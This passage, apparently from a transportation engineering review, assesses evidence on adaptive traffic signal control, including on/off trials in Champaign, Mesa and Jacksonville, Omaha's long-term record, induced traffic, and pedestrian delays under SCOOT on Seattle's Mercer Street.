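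Hutton and colleagues checked for this and found that total traffic before and after installation differed by less than 4%. But their total includes late-night counts, which rose by 71%. Counts in the four daytime periods fell by about 8% overall, and at the southern end of the road, northbound daytime counts fell by 37%. Lighter traffic may therefore explain part of the daytime improvement, but not the late-night improvement, because late-night trips got faster in both directions despite the extra traffic.

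Seasonal differences can distort a before-and-after comparison. Hutton and colleagues surveyed only on school days, which removes one difference between November and September. The short-term crash comparison in Florida used the seven months before installation and the seven months after. At Panama City Beach, only the later months included the spring-break season, so the 41% rise in crashes there is partly a comparison between different times of year.

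According to FHWA, the largest source of uncertainty about the benefits of adaptive signals is the quality of the signal timing they replaced. It notes that some reports of great success, including 90% fewer stops, compared the new system with badly configured or long-outdated timing. It also sees no reason to expect adaptive signals to beat a good fixed-time plan when traffic is stable.

Route 291 shows how much the baseline can matter on a single road. The old timing strongly favoured northbound traffic in the morning and neglected southbound traffic. With InSync, southbound trips became 32% faster, while northbound trips in the morning peak took about 4 seconds longer, a change that was not statistically significant. A new fixed-time plan might have achieved some of the southbound gain at northbound drivers' expense. State engineers had retimed the road fairly often and assumed that doing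 so again wouldn't help much, but Hutton and colleagues did not test this.

A before-and-after study also can't measure how much less effective fixed timing becomes as traffic patterns change. The first survey records how the old timing performed on one date, but not how much worse it would have performed by the second survey. To find out, engineers would have to run the old timing again on the same road, but FHWA notes that people outside the profession often think it imprudent to switch off an expensive new system.

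## Trials that switch the system off and on

Some cities have switched off their new systems to test them. In an on/off trial, engineers run the adaptive system on some days and the baseline, usually the old timing, on others, and compare results from the same roads. If traffic grows by 3% a year, traffic levels in surveys two years apart differ by about 6%, which can change delay a lot at a junction near capacity. In surveys two weeks apart, they differ by about 0.1%.

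Switching more than once also helps. If the system is off in weeks 1 and 4 and on in weeks 2 and 3, the average date is the same for both, so steady growth in traffic cancels out. Engineers can also give each type of control the same number of Mondays and Fridays. A single storm or school holiday then has less influence on the result. A trial that switches only once lacks these protections, although it still leaves less time for traffic to change than most before-and-after studies.

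### Power Road

FHWA describes a better-designed trial on Power Road in Mesa, Arizona. Over two months, engineers ran adaptive control and the existing coordinated timing for about the same number of days each, spread evenly across the week. Traffic counts showed no significant difference in demand patterns between the two sets of days.

Average travel times were also nearly the same. Under adaptive control, test cars took 2 to 16 seconds longer on seven of eight routes and 20 seconds less on the other. Travel times measured by Bluetooth differed negligibly on average.

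Travel times on Power Road became more predictable in one direction and less predictable in the other, a shift the averages did not show. FHWA names southbound as the favoured direction in one place and northbound in another. On weekdays between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., the share of cars arriving on green in one direction was 15 to 21 percentage points lower under adaptive control at the only junction with detectors that could measure it.

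The city wanted coordination in both directions, and the adaptive system did not provide it. The system did make progress on a different goal, sharing green time more evenly among all the movements at a junction. A set number of vehicles also passed most of the counters in slightly less time with the adaptive system. Whether it succeeded therefore depends partly on whose goal the evaluation uses.

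Percentages were misleading here too. On Sundays at the quietest junction, adaptive control sometimes made over 60% better use of green time early in the morning and late in the evening, but only one or two vehicles were waiting then, so the total benefit was negligible.

### Champaign, 2013 to 2015

Illinois tested SynchroGreen, one of the two systems in the Florida study of eight roads, at six junctions on Neil Street in Champaign. Installation began in April 2015. Engineers turned the system off in December 2016 for more tuning, turned it on again on April 3, 2017, and shut it down permanently on May 5.

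Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, compared traffic in 2013 and December 2015. They divided it into 83 lane groups, each covering the lanes for one movement at one time of day. Traffic had grown significantly in 48% of the groups. A revision later in 2018 lowered this figure to 33% and the share of groups counted as improved from 51% to 41%.

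Even the revised result depends heavily on how the researchers allowed for traffic growth. A lane group could count as improved if it carried more traffic without a matching increase in delay or queues. Delay fell significantly on only about 9 lane groups and queues on about 11, yet 34 counted as improved, so at least 14 must have qualified because traffic grew. This is a reasonable way to judge a signal, but it requires an estimate of how the old timing would have performed with the extra vehicles.

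### Champaign, off and on in 2017

In a later volume with the same title, Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues (2019) compared the old coordinated plan in February and March 2017 with adaptive control in April. Traffic did not change significantly on 72% of 57 lane groups, rose on 7% and fell on 21%, so traffic growth can't explain a general increase in delay.

Delay while stopped rose significantly on 23 lane groups (40%), stayed about the same on 32 (56%) and fell on 2 (4%). These figures follow the volume's table of test results; its abstract swaps the first two percentages. Queues grew on 35% of lane groups and shrank on none.

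The final report in the series, by Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues (2019), separates the main road from the side streets:

| Performance under adaptive control | Neil Street, 2015 | Side streets, 2015 | Neil Street, 2017 | Side streets, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 34% | 50% | 7% | 4% |
| Unchanged | 26% | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| Worse | 40% | 14% | 63% | 61% |

In 2015 the system favoured the side streets and made conditions worse on the main road. In 2017 both got worse. The 2017 ratings are slightly harsh, because 7 of the 35 lane groups rated worse had no significant change in delay or queues. They were rated worse because traffic had fallen but delay hadn't.

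The size of the changes matters more than the number of lane groups. Multiplying each change in average delay by the traffic it affected gives a rough total for the three hours of the day that the researchers studied. Drivers' total stopped time rose from about 25 hours to 34 on Neil Street and from about 29 hours to 41 on the side streets. These estimates cover five of the junctions and leave out most turning traffic, but stopped time rose by more than a third on both kinds of street, so it is hard to argue that drivers on one gained at the expense of drivers on the other.

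Much of the added delay probably came from platoons arriving at the wrong time. At Devonshire Drive in the evening peak, southbound platoons arrived at a good time in 89% of cycles under the old plan and 33% under adaptive control. For 15 of the 35 lane groups that got worse, the researchers found no reasonable explanation.

This trial switched the type of control only once, so anything else that changed between March and April could have affected the result. For most junctions, the researchers analysed video from a single day under each type of control. Their statistical tests treat each signal cycle as a separate observation, but 30 cycles recorded on one unusual afternoon would all be affected by whatever made it unusual.

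Travel times along Neil Street, which the researchers measured on three days under each type of control, support the result. In the busiest directions, northbound trips in the morning peak took 45 seconds longer under adaptive control, and southbound trips in the evening peak took 52 seconds longer, an increase of about 31%. An earlier comparison of 2014 with 2016 found increases of 32 and 48 seconds for the same trips.

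### Kirby Avenue and the shutdown

Benekohal and colleagues also watched Kirby Avenue, a side street where traffic leaving the university builds up in the evening. Under adaptive control, the queue failed to clear during the green light in 40% to 62% of cycles, depending on the day. The researchers call this much worse than one would reasonably expect from an adaptive system.

The old plan had left a queue in 48% and 52% of cycles on two earlier days. Across all the cycles observed, adaptive control left a queue in 40 of 78 and the old plan in 29 of 58, or roughly half in each case.

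Still, the adaptive system missed a chance to reassign unused green time, which a fixed plan cannot do. The researchers studied video from one evening of 20 cycles in which the Kirby Avenue queue failed to clear. In 14 of them, Neil Street had unused green time and the road beyond the junction had space. Moving that time to Kirby Avenue would have helped drivers there without delaying traffic on the main road.

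The system also left some green time unused when Garth Brooks gave three concerts nearby in late April, although the road ahead was often full. The study includes no comparable event under the old plan. Short on/off trials will often miss rare events, and handling those events is one of the main reasons to buy an adaptive system.

The crash results are more encouraging but come from a before-and-after comparison. There were about a third fewer multi-vehicle crashes that caused injury or death than expected, but the difference was not significant at the usual 95% level. Total crashes hardly changed. Slower driving could partly explain the drop in injury and fatal crashes, since average speeds between junctions fell by 6 miles an hour southbound in the evening peak. However, crashes in that direction did not fall noticeably more than elsewhere.

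Illinois shut the system down mainly because engineers were unsure how it would perform if part of it failed. In its last week, they also saw it cause needless backups on side streets while Neil Street was nearly empty.

### Mayport Road

A trial near Jacksonville, Florida, had a better result. *Evaluation of Arterial Corridor Improvements and Traffic Management Plans in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of InSync on a 4.1-mile, 14-signal route to the Mayport naval station. The researchers collected data on two days in March 2019 with the system on and two days in April with it off.

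Average southbound travel time was 10.2 minutes with the system on and 12.9 with it off, a reduction of 21%. Northbound travel time was 4% lower. The researchers think northbound traffic gained little because the old timing already served it well.

They also counted queues at two junctions. At Wonderwood Drive, where southbound trips begin, the southbound queue in the evening peak was about 7 vehicles per lane longer with the system on. The researchers suggest that InSync was holding cars there to form platoons. Test cars waited about 10 seconds longer at that signal but saved 3 minutes over the whole route. Westbound queues on the side street also grew in the evening, by one or two vehicles per lane.

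At the other junction, with State Road A1A, the evening queue for the main movements on Mayport Road fell by about 5 or 6 vehicles. Elefteriadou and colleagues also report a net improvement on the side streets, but their counts don't clearly support this. The queue of eastbound cars turning right, by far the busiest side-street movement, grew in all three periods of the day. Most other side-street queues changed by less than one vehicle.

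It is also unclear whether traffic was the same during the two surveys. The tables of traffic counts are dated 2016 and 2017, before the system was running. If those dates are right, the study has no traffic counts from the trial itself. A difference in traffic probably doesn't explain the main-road gain, which is large, but it might explain the small changes on side streets.

### The ramp-meter shutdown

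The best-known trial of this kind involved ramp meters, signals that let cars onto a freeway one or two at a time. They keep the freeway moving by making drivers wait on the ramp. Drivers in Minneapolis–St Paul complained about these waits, and Minnesota's legislature ordered a test. In autumn 2000, the state turned off about 430 ramp meters for roughly six weeks.

The consulting firm Cambridge Systematics published the results in *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). With the meters off, freeways carried 9% less traffic, and 14% less at the height of the peak. Freeway travel times rose by 22%, and seasonally adjusted crashes in peak periods rose by 26%. Traffic on the parallel main roads in the study did not change significantly.

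Ramp waits were a displaced cost that every driver could see, and removing them made the whole system worse. But the meters saved little time on average. After subtracting ramp waits, the firm estimated that they saved about 25,000 hours a year, or roughly 100 hours per working day across the whole metropolitan area. Most of the benefit came from fewer crashes and from 2.6 million fewer hours of unexpected delay. The firm put the net benefit at about $40 million a year, even though the meters increased fuel use.

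An evaluation that measured only average travel time would have found little difference between having the meters on and off, while looking only at the ramps would have supported removing them. The complaints were still useful, because the state limited waits at most ramps to four minutes when it turned the meters back on.

### Choosing the baseline

The results of an on/off trial depend on the quality of the old timing as much as those of a before-and-after study do. Benekohal and colleagues wrote that the old plan in Champaign was "close to an optimal operation", which made it very hard to beat.

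The old timing on Mayport Road probably left more room for improvement. In the evening peak, southbound test cars lost 138 seconds at Plaza Road and 99 at Mazama Road with the system off, and nothing at either with it on. Together, those two savings exceed the reduction for the whole trip, because delay increased at several other signals. Such long waits at a few places suggest the old timing was badly coordinated there. Better offsets might have removed much of the delay without adaptive control.

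Elefteriadou and colleagues recommend recalibrating the old system before measuring it. A city that also wanted to know how much drivers had gained over the original timing could alternate between that timing, the recalibrated timing and the adaptive system.

### Interference

Some evaluations use a second street as the control instead of switching the system off. Both streets have the same weather, season and fuel prices. This works only if the new signals don't affect the second street, but they usually do affect a nearby one, a problem statisticians call interference.

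Suppose a city installs adaptive signals on one road and uses a parallel road as the control. Some drivers switch to the improved road. Trips there become 12 seconds faster, and trips on the quieter parallel road become 4 seconds faster. Evaluators subtract 4 from 12 and report a gain of 8 seconds, which understates the benefit to drivers on both roads.

The error is worse if the system pushes traffic onto the parallel road. If trips on the first road become 12 seconds faster and trips on the parallel road become 4 seconds slower, the evaluation will show a gain of 16 seconds, because it counts the 4-second delay as part of the benefit.

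Neighbouring junctions on the same road also interfere with each other. On Mayport Road in the evening, southbound delay fell by 99 seconds at Mazama Road and rose by 36 seconds at A1A, the next signal. At midday, the southbound queue at A1A nearly doubled. Elefteriadou and colleagues suggest that the improvement upstream may have sent more traffic into that queue. An experiment that used Mazama Road as the test junction and A1A as the control would have exaggerated the benefit.

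A trial that switches the adaptive signals on and off across the whole area at once can compare the same streets at different times, so it doesn't need separate control streets. But the survey still has to cover the streets to which the system might shift delays or other problems.

### Switchbacks and carry-over

A switchback experiment is an on/off trial that switches many times, often in random order. Ride-hailing companies use them because drivers and passengers in a city affect each other, so a new rule tested on half of them would also affect the other half. Random order keeps the schedule from lining up with a regular event, such as a weekly market.

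The main difficulty is carry-over, where one period affects the next. Shortly before 5:30 one evening in Champaign, 17 cars were still waiting on Kirby Avenue when their green ended. If engineers had switched to the old plan then, it would have started with a queue left over from the adaptive system, and those cars' delay would have been wrongly counted against the old plan. Signals also need time to adjust after a switch. SCOOT, for example, changes its stored timing in small steps.

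Short periods make this worse. Suppose adaptive control saves 10 seconds per trip, but for 20 minutes after each switch, traffic behaves as if the previous timing were still running. If engineers switch every hour, each period contains 20 minutes of the other system's results and 40 minutes of its own. The measured saving is then 10 × (40 − 20)/60, or 3.3 seconds. With 14-hour periods, it would be 9.5 seconds. Discarding the first 20 minutes after each switch would recover the full 10 seconds, provided the engineers estimated the length of the carry-over correctly.

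Switching overnight is a simple way to avoid carrying queues over from one type of control to the other, because the roads are nearly empty by then, but it leaves fewer periods to compare. Over forty weekdays, engineers who switch daily get 20 days of each type of control. Those who switch weekly get only four weeks of each, so a single week of bad weather affects their results much more.

Drivers who might change route after several weeks of faster trips have no reason to do so if the control system changes every day. A daily switchback therefore measures how adaptive control performs with roughly the same routes as before. In the Cottbus simulation, it would have largely missed both the time that rerouting added in the inner city and the time it saved across the whole network. To measure the effect after drivers have adjusted, engineers would have to leave each system running for weeks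 or months, and seasonal changes and traffic growth would again become a problem.

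## Records that follow a system for years

If an adaptive system runs long enough for drivers to change their routes, the record mixes three effects of time. Faster trips may induce more traffic. The adaptive system may get worse as its detectors fail and its settings go out of date. The old fixed-time plan would also have got worse if the city had kept it, so the adaptive system can improve relative to it even while trips get slower.

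### Omaha, 2019 and 2020

Sharma, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor*, followed an adaptive system at 9 signals on Dodge Street and 22 on 84th Street, two main roads in Omaha, Nebraska. The city first switched the system on in June 2019, but travel time on Dodge Street did not change significantly. The supplier, Intelight, then adjusted the settings and updated the software, and the city introduced the new version in January 2020. The city went back to the old timing for the first week of February to provide a baseline, and returned to adaptive control on February 10.

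The second version made trips on Dodge Street slower by every measure:

| Direction and method | Old timing | Adaptive control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound, test cars | 300 seconds | 334 seconds | +11% |
| Westbound, test cars | 335 seconds | 372 seconds | +11% |
| Eastbound, Bluetooth | 295 seconds | 321 seconds | +9% |
| Westbound, Bluetooth | 288 seconds | 343 seconds | +19% |

Only the first and last of these increases were significant at the 95% level, and the baseline covers a single week. The evening peak was much worse than the average. Between 5 and 6 p.m., westbound trips measured by Bluetooth rose from 5.1 to 8.5 minutes. The city stopped using adaptive control on Dodge Street during the evening peak.

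The adaptive system ran longer cycles than the old plan at most times of day, but shorter ones in the evening peak on Dodge Street. The shorter cycles left less green time in total, which probably added to the congestion, but they shortened waits on side streets. Sharma and colleagues write in their executive summary that side-street delay fell at most junctions in peak periods, but their detailed results support this only for the evening peak on Dodge Street. Side-street delay rose at most other times on Dodge Street, and on 84th Street it rose at most junctions throughout the day, except in the evening.

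In the evening peak, Dodge Street drivers lost time while side-street drivers saved some. Dodge Street is the busiest main road in Omaha, so drivers as a whole probably lost time. At most other times, drivers on both Dodge Street and the side streets lost time.

The consulting firm Iteris made test drives on 84th Street in both directions during five periods of the day. Average travel time rose by 2% to 11% in seven of the ten combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The largest change was for southbound trips in the evening peak, previously the slowest on the road, whose average time fell from 883 seconds to 753. Bluetooth readings only partly confirm this improvement, because they show southbound trips getting faster between 5 and 6 p.m. but slower between 4 and 5.

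City staff noticed some benefits that travel times don't measure. They rarely had to step in when a lane closed or a crash disrupted traffic, and few queues failed to clear during a green light. Complaints did not increase. But staff found that the system coordinated neighbouring signals badly and that its choice of offsets was hard to understand.

*Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (2021), the Nebraska Department of Transportation's short brief on the study, repeats the finding that trips got slower. It also gives "improvements in the traffic" as a reason the state could extend adaptive control to other places, but the results don't support this.

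### When traffic collapsed

Five weeks after the city returned to adaptive control, the COVID-19 lockdown emptied the roads. The system shortened its cycles on both roads, as it should. A fixed-time plan would have kept drivers and pedestrians waiting through cycles meant for normal traffic until somebody changed it.

Coordination did not improve in the same way. Sharma and colleagues measured it with the platoon ratio, which is the share of vehicles arriving on green divided by the green share of the cycle. A ratio of 1 means vehicles arrive on green no more often than they would by chance. At most times of day, the ratio was lower during the lockdown than under the old plan in February, even though traffic was much lighter. Trips on Dodge Street took about 4.9 minutes in each direction, roughly the same as under the old plan with normal traffic. The city didn't run the old plan during the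 lockdown, so the study can't show whether it would have been faster or slower in light traffic.

By the summer, with most restrictions lifted, trips averaged 5.4 minutes eastbound and 5.3 westbound, significantly longer than in the baseline week. But commuting had changed, the season was different and the city had turned off adaptive control in the evening peak, so these figures don't show whether the system was getting better or worse. The lockdown also prevented a planned comparison of crashes.

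### Whether better signals attract traffic

The best evidence that faster roads attract traffic comes from econometric studies of added road capacity. Governments tend to widen roads where they expect traffic to grow, so growth after a widening doesn't prove that the new lanes caused it. Fulton and colleagues (2000) and Cervero and Hansen (2002) used statistical models to separate cause from effect, and both found that added capacity leads to more driving.

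Drivers respond to the time they save, whether it comes from a new lane or a better signal, so signal improvements should also attract some traffic, though probably less than new lanes do. Adding a third lane in each direction raises a road's capacity by half. Giving the main road 52 seconds of green instead of 48, as in the SCOOT example, raises its capacity by 8% and cuts the side street's by 12.5%, so some trips become less attractive. Better offsets can save time without adding any capacity. The effect could be larger if a city improves signals over a wide area, and the University of Leeds' online review *Urban traffic control systems* warns that a shift towards driving could then erode the benefits.

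Day, Brennan and colleagues (2010), in *Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Signal Retiming*, tested directly for induced traffic on State Road 37 in Noblesville, Indiana. In July 2009, engineers changed the offsets in the fixed-time plan for Saturdays. The median northbound trip became 1.9 minutes shorter, or about 20%. The researchers collected northbound counts over 21 months and adjusted them for the time of year. They compared 36 Saturdays before the change with 29 after it, leaving out a public holiday and a snowstorm.

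Average traffic rose 2.6%, from 17,670 vehicles a day to 18,133. The increase was not statistically significant, and Day and colleagues concluded that demand on Saturdays hardly responds to a saving of this size. The counts are too imprecise to support that conclusion, since they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 6%. A 6% rise would take a junction from 90% saturation to 95%, where delay is much higher. The study also had no comparison road, so even a clear increase could have come from general growth. The researchers point out that weekday commuters might respond more, because a daily saving gives them a stronger reason to change route.

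A later study of the same road, *Assessing Longitudinal Arterial Performance and Traffic Signal Retiming Outcomes* (Lavrenz, Day and colleagues, 2015), reports that traffic grew by about 36% between 2010 and 2015, while engineers retimed the signals three times. The total probably includes vehicles at a signal that opened in 2012, because arrivals per junction grew by only 16% on weekdays and 25% on Saturdays. The state also widened the interchange at the road's southern end during those years, which may have drawn in more traffic. The counts can't show how much of the growth, if any, came from better signals.

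FHWA modelled the question instead, using estimates of how drivers in Portland, Oregon, respond to travel time. Induced traffic offset some of the benefit of better signal timing, but trips were still faster than before. A 3% increase in traffic lengthened travel time by only about 1.2%. This is reassuring for a road with spare capacity, but the same 3% would add more delay at a junction that is almost full.

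Pollution is even harder to follow than traffic. *Vehicle emission models alone are not sufficient to understand full impact* describes a two-week field study at a London junction where engineers lengthened the signal cycle. A model predicted that nitrogen oxide emissions near the junction would fall by 23%. After adjustment for traffic and background pollution, measured concentrations fell by 21% when the sensors were downwind of the traffic but rose by 23% when they were upwind. Wind direction affected the measurements far more than the signal change did. The study was also too short for induced traffic to build up.

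### How fast a fixed-time plan ages

The Department for Transport's estimate that fixed-time plans lose about 3% of their effectiveness a year matches research by Bell in 1986. The University of Leeds review describes his result as an extra 3% reduction in delay under SCOOT for each year that the fixed-time plan ages. Early trials in Glasgow and Coventry found that SCOOT cut delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date plans. If the gap widens by 3 percentage points a year, SCOOT would cut delay by 21% compared with a three-year-old plan and 42% compared with a ten-year-old one.

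If a city maintains its signals by retiming them every three years, its plan is on average a year and a half old, and SCOOT's average advantage would be 16.5%, rather than either of those figures. A US government brochure, *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*, recommends retiming at least every two to three years, and more often where an area is changing quickly.

A more recent measurement comes from State Road 37. Each time engineers retimed the signals, they compared the old and new plans within a few weeks of each other, so traffic had little time to change. The difference is roughly what the old plan had lost, plus any improvement in the engineers' method. On Saturdays, the first retiming cut the combined cost of travel time and unpredictability by 8.5%, and the next two, after gaps of three and two years, cut it by about 2.5% each. The average weekday cut was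 6%. These percentages apply to the whole trip, including time spent driving freely, so they understate the share of delay removed and aren't directly comparable with Bell's 3%.

The retimings also shifted costs between the two directions of the main road, though each produced a net gain. In 2010, weekday northbound drivers gained about $1.5 million a year in time and predictability, and southbound drivers lost about $0.9 million. In 2015, southbound drivers gained about $1.3 million and northbound drivers lost about $0.8 million. The main road's total green time hardly changed over the five years, so its drivers did not gain by taking green time from the side streets, but Lavrenz and colleagues did not measure side-street delay.

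Regular retiming is cheap compared with a new system. Sharma and colleagues cite a cost of up to $4,500 per junction. In 2010, the US National Academies published a survey of more than 40 agencies with adaptive signals. The median installation cost was about $45,000 per junction, enough for ten retimings at $4,500 each. But the installation cost often included new controllers and communications that the city might have needed anyway. Cities also have to find staff and money for retiming every few years.

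### How an adaptive system wears down

Adaptive systems need maintenance too. Engineers must set limits, preferred offsets and estimates of driving time, and these can go out of date just as a fixed-time plan can. The National Academies survey calls the belief that adaptive systems can adjust themselves indefinitely one of the biggest myths about them.

About 65% of the agencies named detectors as the hardest part of the system to maintain. Roadworks can tear up a detector loop or move traffic away from it. One agency reported that it could not identify a failed camera unless somebody watched the junction constantly.

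A partial fault can do more harm than a complete failure, because the system may keep using the bad data. At the hypothetical junction from the SCOOT example, suppose the side street's detector misses one car in four, so that it counts 375 vehicles an hour instead of 500. A system that equalises saturation will give the main road about 56 seconds of green and the side street about 24. Its data will show both roads at 80% saturation, but the side street will really be at 106%, and its queue will grow for as long as the peak lasts. Main-road trips will get faster, so an evaluation limited to the main road would count the fault as an improvement.

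Staff must notice and correct such faults, but 60% of the agencies had too few people to operate and maintain their systems to their full potential. The National Academies survey describes systems entering a "hibernating mode", where they keep running while performance slowly declines. Some cities eventually replace them with conventional signals, and the operators of Newberry Road did so within months.

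Most agencies were more positive about their own systems. About 79% said performance had held up since installation, and 21% said it had not. But few had repeated their evaluation, so most of these answers are opinions. The survey also probably under-represents cities that had already abandoned adaptive control. Agencies estimated that maintaining good signal timing cost about a quarter less with adaptive signals than with conventional ones.

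A system can also improve over time if engineers work on it. According to the University of Leeds review, the adaptive system UTOPIA in Turin raised the average speed of private traffic by 9.5% in 1985, compared with an earlier responsive system, and by 15.9% in 1986 after tuning. Omaha's second version was slightly better than its first, but still worse than the old plan.

Old equipment is a problem for every kind of signal, but a broken detector matters more to an adaptive system than to a fixed-time plan, which can run without one. Norman (2026), in *ITS UK calls for urgent action on failing road traffic signals*, describes a campaign by a British industry body that warns of widespread deterioration, though its industry would benefit from the investment it wants.

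### Telling the three effects apart

An invented example shows what a city would have to measure. When it installs an adaptive system, average delay falls from 60 seconds to 50. Three years later, engineers try four kinds of timing on the same roads within a few weeks:

| Timing tested in year three | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Original fixed-time plan | 72 seconds |
| Newly calculated fixed-time plan | 63 seconds |
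| Adaptive system as it stands | 58 seconds |
| Adaptive system after repairs and retuning | 54 seconds |

A comparison with the survey from before installation would show a saving of only 2 seconds, from 60 to 58. An on/off trial would show a saving of 14 seconds against the original plan and 5 seconds against the new plan. Ageing has added 9 seconds of delay to the original plan, and decay has added 4 seconds to the adaptive system. Even after repairs, delay under the adaptive system is 4 seconds longer than it was at first, probably because traffic has increased.

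None of the four tests can show whether the new signals attracted that traffic. Drivers chose their routes before each test, and because of hysteresis they might keep them even if the city restored the old timing for months. Engineers would need traffic counts from before installation on the improved road, on roads that drivers might have left, and on similar roads too far away for the signals to affect. The Florida study made a similar comparison between crashes and county trends. If traffic grew equally on the distant roads, the new signals probably didn't cause the growth.

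The existing studies can separate some of these effects. The Indiana retimings isolate the ageing of a fixed-time plan fairly well because they compare old and new timing in nearly the same traffic. Omaha's February comparison shows how the adaptive system performed against one old plan at one moment, but not how either would have aged. Most of the evidence on how adaptive systems decay comes from operators' reports. Induced traffic from better signals remains the least certain of the three effects, since the most direct test could not distinguish a 6% increase from none.

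## Pedestrians and bus passengers on Mercer Street, Seattle

Most of the road studies described so far measured drivers' time but not pedestrians'. In Seattle, pedestrians complained within weeks of an adaptive system's launch, and the city changed some of its settings in response. The city described much of what happened in its own posts, but nobody published a measurement of how much time pedestrians lost.

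Mercer Street carries traffic between the Uptown district and Interstate 5, the main freeway through Seattle. It passes through South Lake Union, where Amazon has its headquarters, so many people also need to cross it on foot. In spring 2017 the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) switched on SCOOT at 32 junctions on Mercer Street and nearby streets. In its launch announcement, *City of Seattle introduces Mercer Adaptive Signal System To Keep Traffic Moving* (2017), SDOT promised reliable travel times, better bus operations and lower emissions.

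*Mercer corridor project shows there are no silver bullets* (Seattle Transit Blog, 2017) reported the city's early data. In the evening peak, eastbound trips towards the freeway were 2.7 minutes faster, while westbound traffic moved slightly more slowly. From the change in average speed, the blog estimated that an eastbound trip of about a mile took 9.3 minutes, down from 12.

### Why the walk signals got shorter

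A pedestrian signal shows "walk" to let people start crossing, then a flashing "don't walk" to give them time to finish. Seattle at the time assumed a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second for many crossings. At that speed, crossing a 70-foot street takes 20 seconds.

Under SCOOT, the walk signal no longer appeared in every cycle, and at many crossings pedestrians had to press a button to get it. SDOT's *Adapting to Mercer Street* explains that showing the walk signal when nobody was waiting would slow everyone else down, including pedestrians on adjacent streets. SDOT had detectors for cars, buses and bicycles, but the system could register pedestrians only when they pressed the button.

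Giving people time to cross Mercer Street can reduce the green time for traffic on it. Suppose the crossing needs 32 seconds, including 7 seconds of walk display, and the few cars on the side street need only 12 seconds of green. Each walk display that nobody uses then takes 20 seconds of green away from Mercer Street.

SDOT also shortened the walk displays, saying in MyNorthwest's *Mercer Mess traffic improvement creates issues for pedestrians* (2017) that the system needed flexibility to react to side-street demand. Once a walk display starts, the signal must complete the flashing stage before giving conflicting traffic a green light. If the walk display stayed on throughout Mercer Street's green, SCOOT would have to start the flashing stage 20 seconds before ending that green at a 70-foot crossing. With a 7-second walk display, the flashing stage finishes after 27 seconds, and SCOOT can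 then end the green at any moment.

The television station KIRO 7 found that most signals along Mercer Street now gave people 15 to 25 seconds to cross, down from nearly a minute. Someone who reaches the kerb 10 seconds into a 60-second green has to wait for the next cycle while cars beside them keep moving.

### The complaints

In *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb*, Ostrow (2017) reported that people were waiting more than three minutes to cross. The article appeared in The Urbanist, a nonprofit news site that later joined a coalition opposing new adaptive signals. Ostrow also noted that, by the city's figures, westbound trips had become slower and eastbound morning trips were only 18 seconds faster.

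Ostrow doesn't say how many people waited three minutes, or how often. But such waits are plausible if the signals were skipping the walk display. In a 120-second cycle with a 7-second walk display, nobody should wait more than 113 seconds if the display appears every cycle. If the signal skips it once, the longest wait is 233 seconds.

On May 30, 2017, local groups took 35 people along the route, including SDOT's director and the city traffic engineer. According to Ostrow, the signal at First Avenue North skipped several cycles while the group waited to cross Mercer Street. This is better evidence than one person's complaint because the officials responsible for the signals were there. SDOT said it was willing to stop the skipping, lengthen crossing times and include pedestrian delay in future evaluations. It did not clearly commit to automatic walk displays or to priority for buses crossing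 Mercer Street.

Complaints are a poor guide to the average wait, because people who have a bad experience are more likely to write in. Even the readers who commented on the Seattle Transit Blog article had different experiences. One reported taking about seven minutes to reach the diagonally opposite corner at Terry Avenue. Another had crossed Mercer Street several times in three months and found the waits long but not unusual for a six-lane road.

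### The correction

About two months after the launch, SDOT lengthened the walk display at six junctions. Its *More Time to Walk along Mercer* lists increases from 7 seconds to 15 at Fairview, Westlake and Dexter Avenues, and from 7 to 40 at Terry, Sixth and Taylor Avenues. If people arrive at random and the display appears in every 120-second cycle, the average wait falls from 53 seconds to 46 at the first three junctions and to 27 at the other three.

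These changes helped people crossing the side streets, who walk in the same direction as Mercer Street's traffic. SDOT chose the new times by checking how much green SCOOT was already giving that traffic. SDOT saw no harm to travel times on Mercer Street over the next two weeks.

This suggests that part of the pedestrians' loss had not helped drivers. SDOT gave no travel times to support its finding, and a loss of a few seconds would be hard to detect in two weeks. Still, the result makes sense, because the longer displays mostly used green time that cars already had. Any added delay would mainly affect side-street drivers, who might sometimes wait longer for Mercer Street's green to end. SDOT did not report their delay.

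SDOT also adjusted two junctions in Uptown, which let it cut the signal cycle there by 12 seconds and shorten waits for everyone. Changing the crossings of Mercer Street itself was harder. Packer (2018) writes in *What Does I-5 Ramp Metering Mean for SDOT's Mercer Corridor?* that when SDOT adjusted the time for crossing Mercer Street in November 2017, the walk signal also appeared less often.

### How large the loss would have to be

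The complaints and the correction show that the system harmed pedestrians in a way that the city's evaluation had left out, but not how large the harm was or how common such harms are in other cities. The published measures covered only vehicles' speed, travel time, reliability and numbers, so nobody can subtract the pedestrians' loss from the drivers' gain.

Traffic counts allow an estimate of how many pedestrians would have had to lose time to cancel the gain. *Deploying SCOOT in Seattle* (2017), by the system's supplier, Siemens, reports 5,465 eastbound vehicles in the three-hour morning peak and 8,785 in the evening. The estimates below assume that every vehicle carried one person the whole route and that SCOOT added one minute to each pedestrian's crossing.

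| Eastbound peak | Saving per vehicle | Total time saved | Crossings that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 18 seconds | 27 hours | About 1,600 |
| Evening | 2.7 minutes | 395 hours | About 24,000 |

The evening threshold is about 250 crossings an hour at each of the 32 junctions over three hours. That is high enough that the evening change may well have been worthwhile overall. The morning threshold is only 17 an hour, and subtracting the time that westbound drivers lost would lower it further, so the morning change could easily have been a net loss. Many drivers use only part of Mercer Street, which would lower both thresholds.

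### Counting vehicles instead of people

According to Seattle Transit Blog, public transport in the area runs north–south, across Mercer Street. The blog lists a dozen bus routes and a streetcar line that could be delayed when the signals favour east–west traffic. Packer objected in 2018 that the system measured how many vehicles got through, not how many pedestrians or bus passengers. Under that measure, a full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it unless engineers give buses extra weight.

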